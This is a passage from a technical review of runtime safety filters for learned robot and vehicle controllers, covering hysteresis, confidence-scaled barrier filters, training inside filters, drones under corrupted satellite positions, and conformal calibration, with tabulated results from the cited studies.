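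Suppose a car at 10 m/s can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and makes a decision every tenth of a second. In one cycle of full acceleration, it would travel about 1 m and its stopping distance would grow by 0.6 m. The backup therefore has to take over when the stopping margin falls below 1.6 m.

If the learned controller regains control at the same threshold at which the backup took over, a small disturbance can make the two alternate rapidly. One solution is hysteresis, which sets a stricter threshold for returning control than for taking it, as a thermostat switches the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses a quantity that shrinks as the backup brings the machine towards a stable state. Control returns only when this quantity has fallen to a chosen fraction of its value at the edge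 of the safe region.

Another solution is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the backup stays in control. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) uses one to let the machine settle before the backup gives up control. Besides causing chatter, switching between two controllers can make a machine unstable even if each controller is stable on its own.

Both solutions have drawbacks. Full braking keeps a car's stopping margin constant, so if the backup takes over at a margin of 1.6 m from a wall and returns control only at 3 m, the car stops 1.6 m from the wall and the policy never regains control to reverse. A two-second dwell time avoids this, but if the obstacle is a pedestrian who steps back after half a second, the car keeps braking for another second and a half. The designer has to choose a condition for returning control that the backup can bring about.

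### Letting confidence set the strictness

Designers of barrier filters usually choose a fixed γ, the share of the remaining margin that each cycle may use up. A small γ slows a reliable policy unnecessarily, while a large one lets an unreliable policy come close to the edge of the safe set. Borquez and Fisac instead adjust γ at every step according to how much they can trust the policy.

The test used a simulated racing car. Its policy had trained on tracks with gentle left-hand corners, and the test tracks had sharper corners and right turns. A second network measured confidence by compressing and reconstructing the policy's laser scans. It reconstructs familiar scans well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error means low confidence. The filter used γ = 0.08 at no confidence and 0.55 at full confidence. Its three fallbacks were to brake while steering straight, fully left or fully right.

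The filter's model assumed a friction coefficient of 1.05. For the slippery tests, Borquez and Fisac lowered the friction to 0.6 without changing the model. Each method drove 60 laps in each condition:

| Method | Normal: completed | Crashed | Lap time | Slippery: completed | Crashed | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 15 | 45 | 23.6 s | 0 | 60 | – |
| Always strict (γ = 0.08) | 60 | 0 | 31.4 s | 60 | 0 | 31.3 s |
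| Always permissive (γ = 0.55) | 60 | 0 | 30.4 s | 48 | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Set by confidence | 60 | 0 | 30.2 s | 60 | 0 | 30.8 s |

The permissive filter also ran out of time on two laps of the slippery track. The filter set by confidence was as safe as the strict one and about as fast on the normal track as the permissive one. It was only 1.2 seconds a lap faster than the strict filter on the normal track and half a second faster on the slippery one.

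On the normal track, this method cannot weaken the guarantee, because every value of γ in the range gives a valid filter. Confidence then affects only speed. On the slippery track none of the filters has a guarantee, and Borquez and Fisac's hypothesis that the adjusted filter will be as safe as the strictest one rests on two conditions:

- The policy is more likely to act unsafely when its confidence is low.
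- Confidence is low where the filter's model is wrong, either because the policy is in unfamiliar states or because the model's errors lead it into such states.

The second condition held in this experiment partly because of the choice of tracks. The confidence score could not detect friction. It fell at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and low friction made the filter's model wrong at those same corners. At a familiar corner covered in ice, the score would stay high and the filter would remain permissive unless a skid took the car somewhere unfamiliar. The first condition may also fail for policies such as OpenVLA, whose own confidence predicted failure poorly.

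### A robot hand that drops things

In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared late and early intervention on a task where failure is hard to foresee. A 16-joint robot hand had to turn and shift an object into one position after another without dropping it. The objects were a knife, a wineglass, a lightbulb and a rubber duck.

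Two of the filters they tested use a learned critic, which estimates how safe the hand will remain after an action. The first lets the policy act until the critic predicts a drop, then switches to a fallback. The second chooses the action closest to the policy's that satisfies

safety of the action ≥ β × safety of the fallback's action.

Two settings, β and α, control how early these filters act. Only the second filter uses β. With β = 0.5, an action may give up half of the safety that the fallback would preserve, and with β = 0.95 only a twentieth, so the filter intervenes sooner. Both filters use α. The critic predicts a range of possible outcomes, and the filter takes the average of the worst fraction α of them (their CVaR). A smaller α makes this estimate more pessimistic.

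A third filter adds a small correction to every action instead of waiting for a predicted drop. In training, it earned a reward for each step the object stayed in the hand. Larger corrections reduced this reward, and a weight w set by how much. The operator can change w at run time, and a lower w allows larger corrections.

The simulation with the rubber duck covered 1,024 sequences of 50 goals:

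| Filter | Goals reached | Drops per 100 goals | Average time to first drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 9.1 | 154 s |
| Late switch, α = 0.5 | 90.8% | 9.4 | 147 s |
| Late switch, α = 0.1 | 79.3% | 8.2 | 154 s |
| Closest action, α = 0.3, β = 0.5 | 89.1% | 8.9 | 144 s |
| Closest action, α = 0.3, β = 0.9 | 87.4% | 6.6 | 185 s |
| Closest action, α = 0.3, β = 0.95 | 82.0% | 4.8 | 230 s |
| Closest action, α = 0.3, β = 0.99 | 28.5% | 1.1 | 389 s |
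| Correction at every step, w = 0.5 | 91.3% | 4.5 | 266 s |

The late switch prevented few drops at either setting. Raising β prevented more but lost increasingly many goals. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 prevented 3.7 drops per 100 goals and lost 53.5 goals, which is worthwhile only if one drop is worse than about 14 missed goals. The filter that corrected every action halved the drops with almost no loss of goals.

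Chuang and colleagues then tested the third filter on a real hand, over 4,800 goals and 13.3 hours. They ran two policies, each with and without the filter. One received the object's position from a motion-capture system, and the other used only a wrist camera. With motion capture, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 goals, but it also reduced the goals reached from 1,142 to 1,098. The hand therefore missed just under four more goals for each drop prevented, which is worthwhile for a fragile object such as a wineglass but not for a rubber duck. With the camera alone, drops fell from 88 to 46. Most of the remaining drops involved the wineglass, whose position the policy estimated badly.

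Many drops came without warning. An object in an apparently stable grasp could slip after a barely visible change in a finger's movement. Chuang and colleagues suggest that this may be why constant small corrections did better than filters that must predict a failure before they act. For a car approaching a wall, by contrast, the stopping distance gives an accurate prediction. Their comparison also used only one simulated object, and all of its filters were learned and had no guarantee.

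Constant correction can also interfere with the task. In one test, the arm moved while the hand spun a lightbulb held high above the palm. The filter kept the bulb in the hand in all ten trials, compared with seven without it, but it almost stopped the fingers in three of its ten trials. When the hand had to pick up the duck and set it upright on a table, it succeeded in seven of ten trials without the filter and three of ten with it, even though the operators had set w to 1.5 to keep the corrections small. Neither the policy nor the filter had been trained on picking up objects.

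## Whether overriding harms the policy it guards

Critics say overrides can do two kinds of harm. A filter may lower the performance a policy can reach, because it rules out actions and interferes with training. It may also disrupt safe behaviour the policy has already learned, making the machine more dangerous. The experiments described so far partly support these criticisms. In Tayal and Nambi's tests, for example, a run-time filter nearly halved the policy's success rate in home navigation. But they added the filter after training, and the outcome can be very different when a policy trains with the filter that will later guard it.

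### Training the policy inside the filter

Suppose a car is approaching a gate that usually opens in time. It can hold its speed, ease off or brake hard. Holding speed earns the most reward on average, even counting the occasional crash into a closed gate. The table gives invented figures for the total reward the car can expect after each proposal. Both filters replace a refused action with hard braking.

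| Proposed action | No filter | Filter that refuses only unsafe actions | Filter that is too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Ease off | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Brake hard | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A policy trained without a filter learns to hold speed. If engineers then add the filter in the middle column, the policy keeps proposing to hold speed, the filter keeps braking, and the car earns 5. A policy trained with that filter in place learns that easing off earns 8, the most any safe policy can earn.

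Nguyen and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, a paper from a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. They train the policy with an ordinary learning algorithm and treat the filter as part of the environment. The policy proposes an action, and the environment responds to whatever the filter lets through. They then deploy the policy with the same filter.

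The theorem requires a perfect filter. Call an action safe if the system is certain to stay in the maximal safe set after it, and write φ(s, a) for the filter's output when the policy proposes action a in state s. A perfect filter has two properties in every state of that set:

- φ(s, a) is safe for every proposal a.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The proof, in the longer 2025 version of the paper, compares two problems. In one, the policy may choose only safe actions. In the other, it may propose anything, but the filter has the last word. Let q(s, a) be the immediate reward of an action plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. A perfect filter can output every safe action and no others, so

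max over all a of q(s, φ(s, a)) = max over safe a of q(s, a).

The left side is the best the policy can do inside the filter, and the right side is the best a safe policy can do. The two problems therefore have the same equation for the value of a state, and that equation has only one solution, so the best achievable reward is the same in both. Also, if training gets within some amount ε of the best reward inside the filter, the filtered policy is within ε of the best safe policy.

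The theorem also guarantees that the system stays safe throughout training, and that an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems will converge with the filter in place. The theorem requires that training runs start in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time, and that the algorithm still explores enough under the filter.

Under these conditions, the theorem shows that a filter need not lower performance below what is safely achievable. The filtered policy may still perform worse than an unsafe one. In the example, the car scores one point less than it would by holding its speed, because the filter forbids crashes, and any other way of forbidding them would lose at least as much. The theorem also gives no limit on how long training takes.

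### Tests with imperfect filters

Nobody can build a perfect filter for a machine with many state variables, so Oh and colleagues tested approximate ones. They used two tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated problems. In one, the policy received 72 sensor readings and had to drive a small car to a goal without touching four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the other, it received 40 readings and had to drive the car around a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall.

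Both filters relied on a learned fallback. One used a neural network to check whether the car was still safe. The other, a predictive filter, simulated up to 100 steps of the fallback and required it to bring the car almost to a standstill.

With five random seeds per method, the simulating filter allowed no violations during training, over 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task. The filter that relied on a network's estimate allowed some, but fewer than either soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm whose runs ended at the first violation, or constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which trains under a cost budget. The filtered policies ended with rewards at least as high as those of SAC and CPO.

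On the circle task, the simulating filter also led to faster learning and a clearly higher final reward than any other method. Oh and colleagues suggest this is because the reward for speed leads an unfiltered car to drive into the wall, which ends the run, whereas the filtered car spends its training time on useful driving. The gain in learning speed was smaller on the goal task, where the shortest path often avoids the obstacles anyway.

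These results show that the method can work with imperfect filters, but they do not directly test the theorem, whose central condition neither filter met. The simulating filter blocks some safe actions because its learned fallback may fail to stop the car when a better one could. It also used an exact simulator of the car's world. For the other filter, the researchers tried several thresholds and kept those with the highest reward and fewest violations, which a designer could not do as freely on a real machine.

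*Turning Safety into Competence* extends the theorem to contests between two robots. If neither robot can do better by changing its strategy while both have perfect filters, neither can do better without the filters either, as long as both use only safe actions. The reason is again that a perfect filter leaves every safe alternative available. In a simulated touchdown game between four-legged robots on a 5.2 × 3 m field, with 3,900 trials per pairing, a policy trained and deployed with a learned filter had a higher win rate than eight other safe-learning methods and was the hardest to exploit. The theorem doesn't cover opponents willing to break the safety rules, and a learned filter is not perfect. *FAITH* (2026), which also trains a policy through a learned filter, makes the same reservation about its deployed controller.

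### Filters that are too strict, too late or later removed

The second property fails for the too-strict filter in the table. That filter prevents the car from easing off, so no amount of training can earn more than 5. Training inside a filter lets the policy adapt to the permitted actions but cannot recover the forbidden ones. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a case on a simulated cart that balances a pole. Removing one term from the filter's training made the filter too restrictive, though still good at preventing failures, and control performance fell.

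A filter that was absent from the policy's training can reduce safety. In *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026), a fixed filter trained in advance lowered the share of safe runs and slowed the task. A filter that kept adapting to the existing policy and its surroundings raised the share of safe runs in a transport task to 80.2%, from 57.8% without a filter. Oh and colleagues instead keep the filter fixed so that the policy can adapt to it.

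A policy trained inside a filter may come to depend on it. In *CBF-RL* (2025), a policy trained with only a barrier filter performed well with the filter and much worse without it. When the researchers also added a safety term to the reward, the policy could reach its goal with no filter at run time. A designer who wants the policy to stay cautious if the filter fails therefore has a reason to train with both.

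### What a policy can learn from a refusal

Even a perfect filter can make learning harder. Suppose a filter requires a car to brake at 2 m/s² or more, and raises any weaker proposal to exactly 2. Proposals of 0, 0.5 and 1 m/s² then produce the same movement and reward, so the learning algorithm has no evidence that 1 is closer to the right answer than 0.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing. They compare two ways of training with a filter that makes the smallest correction. One treats the filter as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do. The other makes it the last layer of the policy and trains through it, as DiffCVaR does. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable value is the same either way, but this does not guarantee that training will reach it.

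When the filter is part of the environment, the estimated value is flat across the refused proposals, so the algorithm has no signal for which way to change the policy. When the filter is part of the policy, changing the proposal in the direction of the correction has zero calculated effect. In a quadrotor-balancing illustration, the policy proposed an unsafe action after 50 updates with the filter in the environment, and the corrected action was not the best safe one.

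A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter acts:

penalty = w × (proposed action − corrected action)².

With w = 1, proposals of 0 and 1 m/s² incur penalties of 4 points and 1 point, which pushes the policy towards 2. Proposing the best safe action itself incurs no penalty. With a perfect filter, the penalty therefore makes relying on correction less rewarding without changing the best achievable reward. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier studies, including one on real quadrotors, which found that such proportional penalties often work better than a constant penalty or none. In their own experiments, aliasing did more damage when the filter was part of the policy, but with suitable remedies that arrangement matched or beat the other on a range of tasks.

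### Blending the policy with its fallback

The problem is worse for a filter that switches to a fallback, because the executed action then does not depend on the proposal at all. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* replaces the switch with a gradual blend, called AutoSafe:

executed action = (1 − λ) × policy's action + λ × fallback's action.

The weight λ depends on the remaining safety margin m, scaled to run from 1 well inside the safe set to 0 at its edge:

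λ = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1).

Training adjusts the sharpness p together with the policy. Suppose the policy would hold speed and the fallback would brake at 5 m/s². With p = 1, the car brakes at 1.9 m/s² when half the margin is left and 4.2 m/s² when a tenth is left. With p = 5, it brakes at 0.4 and 3.0 m/s², so the policy keeps control for longer. When no margin is left, λ is 1 and the fallback takes over completely. The policy's exploration noise also shrinks as λ rises, which makes an accidental violation less likely.

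A blend alters safe actions near the edge, so it is not a perfect filter. The policy can partly compensate. If λ is 0.5 and the fallback brakes at 5 m/s², the policy can output braking of 1 m/s² to produce a blended 3 m/s². To produce less than 2.5 m/s², it would have to output acceleration.

One experiment compared the switch and the blend when the fallback works against the task. The fallback moved a cart with a balanced pole towards position 0, while the task was to hold it at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m. With the switch and a target of 0.1 or 0.2 m, the rate of interventions fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps. At the same time, errors in the estimated values rose sharply and the policy stopped improving. With the blend, the policy relied on the fallback less and less.

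The main comparison covered four simulated tasks. These are averages over five seeds, with violations counted during training:

| Task | No filter: reward | Violations | Switch: reward | Violations | Blend: reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 479 | 74 | 385 | 0 | 478 | 0 |
| Regulating blood glucose | −155 | 24 | −124 | 0 | −131 | 0 |
| Flying a quadrotor to a goal | 0.6 | 2,437 | 17.5 | 50 | 741 | 0 |
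| Walking over uneven ground | 602 | 1,896 | 1,881 | 0.2 | 2,015 | 0 |

Compared with no filter, the switch lowered the reward only on the cart. It raised the reward on the other three tasks, which agrees with Oh and colleagues' finding that a filter can help a policy learn. The blend did far better than the switch on the quadrotor but slightly worse on blood glucose.

The blend's lead over the switch in walking depends on how early the filters act. With a stricter threshold, neither caused a violation, and the switch earned a reward of 1,970 while the blend earned 1,479. The blend's reward fell from 3,485 at the most permissive setting to 1,417 when the fallback had complete control, although the most permissive setting allowed one violation on average. On the cart, the reward hardly changed until the fallback took over completely. A hard switch therefore does not always cause a serious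 failure of learning, though a smooth transition can prevent one.

### Drones with false positions

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) is the clearest test of the claim that an override disrupts learned safe behaviour. The paper simulates about 65 small delivery drones at a time on crossing and merging routes over a city. Once a second, each drone slows down, holds its speed or speeds up, in steps of about 2.6 m/s. Two drones coming within 100 m of each other counts as a near-collision. The policy had learned to avoid near-collisions almost entirely, but only with accurate satellite positions.

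Zongo and Wei then corrupted the positions and speeds in the way that best hides danger, so that drones seem farther apart and closing speeds look harmless. A number R from 0 to 1 sets how bad the corruption is. At R = 1, a position can be wrong by 60 m in each coordinate and a speed by 2 m/s.

They compared two run-time filters that start with the same calculation. Each takes the reported traffic, assumes some maximum corruption, and works out the most dangerous true situation that would fit. If the assumed maximum is 0.7, for example, this moves each drone in a pair up to 42 m towards the other in each coordinate. The filters use the result differently:

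- **Action filtering** gives the policy the reported positions, then checks its action against the worst case. If the action breaks a barrier condition, the filter picks the nearest one that satisfies it.
- **Observation filtering** gives the policy the worst-case positions and carries out whatever it chooses.

The barrier condition uses a margin that combines distance and closing speed. For two drones on the same line, with d for the distance between them, it is

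h = d² − 100² − α × d × closing speed.

The rule lets h fall by at most a fifth each second. With α = 5 s and accurate positions, a drone catching up with another at 5 m/s may hold its speed until it is about 141 m away. It is then eight seconds from a near-collision and needs only two steps of slowing down to stop closing in. The rule works well in this simple case.

In the full simulation, action filtering gave no measurable improvement over the unfiltered policy, whatever corruption it assumed. Observation filtering, with an assumed maximum of 0.7, gave these near-collisions per episode:

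| Corruption R | Unfiltered policy | Observation filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average across levels | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average minimum separation also grew from 250 to 375 m. But when positions were accurate, observation filtering raised the number of near-collisions from about two in 100 episodes to about eight in 100, because the policy reacted to dangers that did not exist. If near-collisions are independent, ten of them would split at least this unevenly by chance about 11% of the time. A real increase is still plausible, because a filter that assumed even more corruption also did worse than the unfiltered policy when positions were accurate.

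### Did the override do the damage?

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the time horizons of the barrier condition and the policy. The barrier condition covers the next second, while the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a whole encounter. A drone that slows for one neighbour may, for instance, get in the way of another behind it. An override can interrupt a learned sequence halfway. Observation filtering leaves the sequence intact and changes only the situation to which the policy responds.

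Some of their results support this. When the filter assumed the maximum corruption and the real corruption was low, it overrode every action, yet the drones were no safer. Giving closing speed more weight made action filtering worse, and at α = 20 s action filtering performed worse than no filter. Observation filtering performed about the same for every α between 1 and 20 s.

But interrupted sequences cannot be the whole explanation. At most settings the action filter changed relatively few decisions, so the policy was still mostly in control and acting on false positions. Observation filtering removed that disadvantage by giving the policy worst-case positions instead. The two methods therefore differ in the positions the policy receives as well as in whether a filter can override its actions. Zongo and Wei did not test a policy that received the worst-case positions and also had its actions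 filtered.

The barrier condition may also be at fault. If it were a valid certificate and its assumptions held, drones that started safe and kept satisfying it could not have near-collisions. Near-collisions continued, even though an action that satisfied the condition was almost always available. One likely reason is that the filter's prediction for the next second includes the drone's own speed change but holds the other drone's speed constant.

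Zongo and Wei are cautious about generalizing their result. They made their condition by hand and added it after training, and the three possible actions allow only coarse corrections. They note that other researchers have succeeded with barriers trained alongside the policy. They compared their filters only with the unfiltered policy, in one simulation, and did not try a reachability filter or a learned recovery policy. Observation filtering has no guarantee because its safety depends on how the policy responds. It also assumes accurate headings, so an attacker who could falsify them might defeat it. Its extra caution could slow traffic, but they did not measure this effect. They accept that action filtering may still be the better choice where a regulator demands proof that an action satisfies a constraint.

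### An experiment that would decide

The drone results are compatible with Oh and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a policy that trained inside a perfect filter and knows the state. Zongo and Wei's policy trained without a filter, acted on false positions, and then had to work with a far from perfect rule. Both results are consistent with the view that overrides do harm when they fit the policy badly, but also with the more pessimistic view that any filter engineers can build will disrupt a policy that plans several steps ahead.

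An experiment in the same drone simulation could help show which of these views is right. Every policy would receive the same worst-case positions, so only the treatment of its actions would differ. Researchers would compare Zongo and Wei's one-second rule with a filter that checks whether an escape manoeuvre still exists over the whole encounter, adding each filter either after training or from the start. Another policy would get the same amount of training but no filter.

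If the one-second rule does no harm once the policy has the worst-case positions, the false positions were the main problem in the original test. If the rule does harm when added late but not when present from the start, the policy should be trained with the filter. If only the filter that looks further ahead avoids harm, the one-second rule itself caused the problem. The pessimistic view gains support if even a policy trained with the filter that looks further ahead has more near-collisions than the policy running without a filter.

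The experiment would also have to record flight times, since drones can avoid each other by hardly moving. It would need far more than 100 episodes per setting, because distinguishing 0.02 near-collisions per episode from 0.03 would take several thousand.

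## What the limit is worth when its own model is wrong

Every guarantee described so far has the form "if the assumptions hold, the machine stays safe". Suppose a filtered car crashes on at most one drive in a million while its model is right, but the model is wrong on one drive in 200. Then

P(crash) ≤ P(crash while the model is right) + P(model wrong),

and the right-hand side is about 0.5%. A tenfold improvement in the filter's proof would hardly change it. The true risk may be far lower, because a wrong model often does no harm, but the proof cannot show that. The four views disagree about what should protect the machine on that one drive in 200.

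### How the assumptions fail

| Failure | Example for a car approaching a wall | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dynamics | The brakes deliver 3 m/s² instead of 5 m/s² | The car slows less than predicted |
| Wrong sensing | The range finder reads a metre too far | Another sensor gives a different distance |
| Unlisted hazard | The failure set includes walls but not holes in the road | Often none |
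| No feasible fallback | Another car cuts in, closer than the stopping distance | No action passes the check |
| Missed deadline | The check takes 0.4 s instead of 0.1 s | A timer |
| Shared fault | Mud covers the camera that both policy and monitor use | A sensor that does not need the camera |

A wrong dynamics model can make a filter too strict as well as too lax. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares two learned safety estimates. One uses a standard model of the machine to predict the next state, and the other is computed directly from the state and action. The model-based estimate did worse when the machine's behaviour changed. At times during the tests, the safety layer was also falsely pessimistic and corrected actions that carried little risk.

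Gao and colleagues point out that a target can be geometrically right but out of date by the time the robot acts on it. A cautious design therefore treats an answer that misses its deadline as a refusal and starts the fallback.

Several small failures can also combine. In a hypothetical case from Wang and colleagues, a robot approaches an obstacle it can no longer see. Its internal state loses the obstacle's position, its model predicts a clear path, the planner chooses that path, and a delay leaves too little time to stop.

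### Faults that the policy and monitor share

Suppose a policy makes a dangerous choice on one drive in 1,000, and the monitor misses one such choice in 100. If the errors are independent, both fail on one drive in 100,000. Now suppose mud blinds the camera they share on one drive in 10,000, and both then fail. Joint failures rise to about 11 in 100,000 drives. A monitor that missed a tenth as many dangerous choices would lower that only to about 10.1, whereas adding a radar could prevent most of the joint failures.

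A shared map causes the same problem if it is missing a wall. A fault in a shared power supply can disable the policy, the monitor and the brakes at once, unless the brakes engage when the power fails. Tests can share faults too. Wang and colleagues note that a model used to evaluate a system provides good evidence only if it is sufficiently independent of that system. A filter tested in the simulator that produced its training data may pass because the filter and the simulator contain the same error.

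Independent sensors matter more when someone may interfere with them deliberately. Accidental sensor errors sometimes exaggerate a danger and sometimes hide it, but an attacker can choose an error that hides it, as in the tests of delivery drones with corrupted satellite positions. Statistics on past errors do not cover such attacks. Sensors that work on different physical principles help because an attacker would have to deceive all of them consistently. If two readings differ by more than the sensors' normal errors, the filter may not be able to determine which is right, but it can act on the one that implies the smaller safety margin.

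### Why a search finds the predictor's mistakes

A learned risk predictor is more likely to let an unsafe action through when a controller uses it to choose among many actions. Suppose every available action has a 5% risk of a crash, the limit is 3%, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one percentage point. An action passes only if the predictor underestimates its risk by at least two points, which happens about 2% of the time. With ten candidates, the chance that at least one passes is 21%, and with 100 it is 90%. The controller then carries out an action whose risk has been badly underestimated. Training a policy against a predictor can have the same effect, because training reinforces whatever lowers the predicted risk.

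Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured this effect for predicted reward, not risk, in *Goodhart in the Planner*. A simulated robot arm had to open a drawer. Its planner considered 256 variations on the plan of an imitation-trained policy, which were scored by a network trained on comparisons between pairs of recorded movements. A "hard" search put nearly all the weight on the best-scoring plans, and a "gentle" search spread the weight more widely.

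The policy alone opened the drawer in all ten runs. With a scorer trained on 500 computer-generated comparisons, the arm succeeded in 18 of 20 runs under gentle search and 11 of 20 under hard search. With a scorer trained on 300 human comparisons, it succeeded in all 20 runs under gentle search and none under hard search, even though that scorer agreed with 97% of the comparisons held back for testing. The failures came from the scorers, since hard search with the true reward succeeded every time.

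Bakshi and Bose also prove how much a search can go wrong. Let σ be the standard deviation of the scorer's error across the candidates. If the planner chooses evenly among the best k of N plans, the true gain over an average candidate satisfies

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ √(N/k − 1).

Suppose the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. The best of 256 plans has a predicted gain of about 2.8, but its guaranteed value is 2.8 − 8.0 = −5.2. The best 64 plans have a lower predicted gain, about 1.3, but a higher guaranteed value, 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4. A less selective search therefore gives a better guarantee.

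A designer has to know σ to use this result, and the usual tests do not measure it. The scorer trained on 500 comparisons was 88% accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's own candidates. Disagreement among five networks understated the error by a factor of up to 2.8, because networks trained on the same comparisons share mistakes. A better method was to rank 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates and limit the search according to how often the scorer agreed with the rankings. With this limit, the arm opened the drawer in all 50 runs with each scorer, though with the human-trained scorer the planner did not search at all.

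Those rankings came from the simulator's true reward, which a real robot lacks. Bakshi and Bose also found that search helped on a window-opening task, however few comparisons the scorer had learned from. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) found that every planner overestimated its return by a similar amount, and found no evidence that a planner combining gradients with sampling exploited the model more than sampling alone. The size of the effect has not yet been measured for risk predictors, but the drawer results are a good reason to test these predictors on the actions that the controller's search selects.

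### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration uses a model's past errors to decide how much extra margin it needs. For the car approaching a wall, it works as follows:

1. Record 99 cases in which the model predicted the next stopping margin, and note by how much it overestimated each one. Underestimates count as zero, since they are harmless.
2. Choose an acceptable error rate α, such as 10%. Sort the n errors and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8 m.
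3. Approve an action only if the predicted margin is at least 0.8 m.
4. While driving, compare each prediction with what happened, and adjust the extra margin.

*Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) points out that an interval extending equally in both directions can be needlessly cautious, which is why ignoring harmless errors matters.

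The second step works because the next error, if it arises in the same way as the 99 recorded ones, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest recorded error. This holds for any distribution of errors, as long as the errors are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability.

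Data from a moving machine usually break this condition. On ice, one bad prediction tends to follow another, and widening the margin changes where the car goes and therefore which errors occur. *Neural Barriers* (2026) calls exchangeability a strong assumption for such data and reports that coverage was too low at the start of its runs. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a method that widens the margin further to allow for changed conditions, but the designer must know how large the change can be.

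The online update in the fourth step avoids the need for exchangeability. It replaces the fixed α with a working value αₜ:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ (α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the extra margin and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, one miss lowers αₜ from 0.1 to 0.055, so the filter uses the 94.5% quantile instead of the 90% one. Each success raises αₜ by 0.005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

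After T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ) / (λT).

With α₁ = 0.1, this is 19/T. After 100 steps, or ten seconds at ten decisions a second, the share could be as high as 29%. After 1,000 steps it is at most 11.9%.

Like an average cost budget, this does not guarantee safety at any particular moment. A filter could meet a 10% error target over a whole drive and still make all its errors while a child was crossing the road.

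### Calibrating a filter that uses camera images

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the online update to a learned reachability value. Its filter, ACoFi, estimates how safe the machine will be after the policy's action. When the next image arrives, the filter computes a new estimate and records how much too high the old one was. It uses these errors to raise the threshold for switching to a learned safe policy. After enough misses, the extra margin becomes infinite and the safe policy takes over.

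In the first test, a simulated car had to reach a goal five times without entering two obstacles. It had trained at constant speed with exact steering. In some tests, random changes could stop it or double its speed, and could cancel or double a steering command. The target error rate was 20%. The table shows how many steps per run, out of about 600, had a learned safety value at or below the required level, averaged over 16 runs:

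| Conditions | Policy alone | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Varying speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Varying steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both varying | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

ACoFi used the safe policy for about 22 steps per run in familiar conditions, compared with 10 for the fixed threshold. The car still reached every goal.

In a second, harder test, a car with more complex dynamics had to use images to find its way among fixed and movable obstacles. Over 1,000 steps, unsafe values occurred on 287 steps with the policy alone, 140 with a fixed threshold and 20 to 54 with ACoFi, depending on its target error rate. But the car reached 5.9 goals per run with the policy alone, compared with 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 to 1.3 with ACoFi.

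These results are weak evidence of safety because the study uses the same learned value to trigger the filter and to measure its success, and does not count collisions with the obstacles. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee "soft" and state that it does not certify the safe policy. They argue that errors in the learned value can be assumed to correlate with changes in true safety. This assumption failed in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone, which ACoFi did not detect.

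### Calibrating a filter for cruise control

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration*, show more clearly what calibration adds. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. They tested 12 fixed controllers in simulation, 11 learned and one hand-written. The car was normal, 20% heavier, on a 3° slope, or both heavier and on the slope with weakened actuators. The lead car either braked once or drove in stop-and-go traffic. They ran each combination from 25 starting positions, for a total of 2,400 episodes of up to 50 seconds.

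An episode counted as safe if there was no collision and the gap never fell below 3 m plus the distance the car travels in 1.5 s. From 500 recorded steps, calibration at the 90% level gave a margin of 0.092, in units that combine errors in speed and distance. Most of the filters checked each action against eight models with different masses, slopes and actuator strengths:

| Filter | Safe episodes |
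|---|---|
| None | 41.7% |
| Barrier rule, one model | 74.4% |
| Calibrated margin, fixed | 88.9% |
| Calibrated margin, standard online update | 89.0% |
| Calibrated margin, their online update | 94.3% |
| Wide fixed margin of 0.45 | 95.3% |
| Barrier rule, all eight models | 99.0% |

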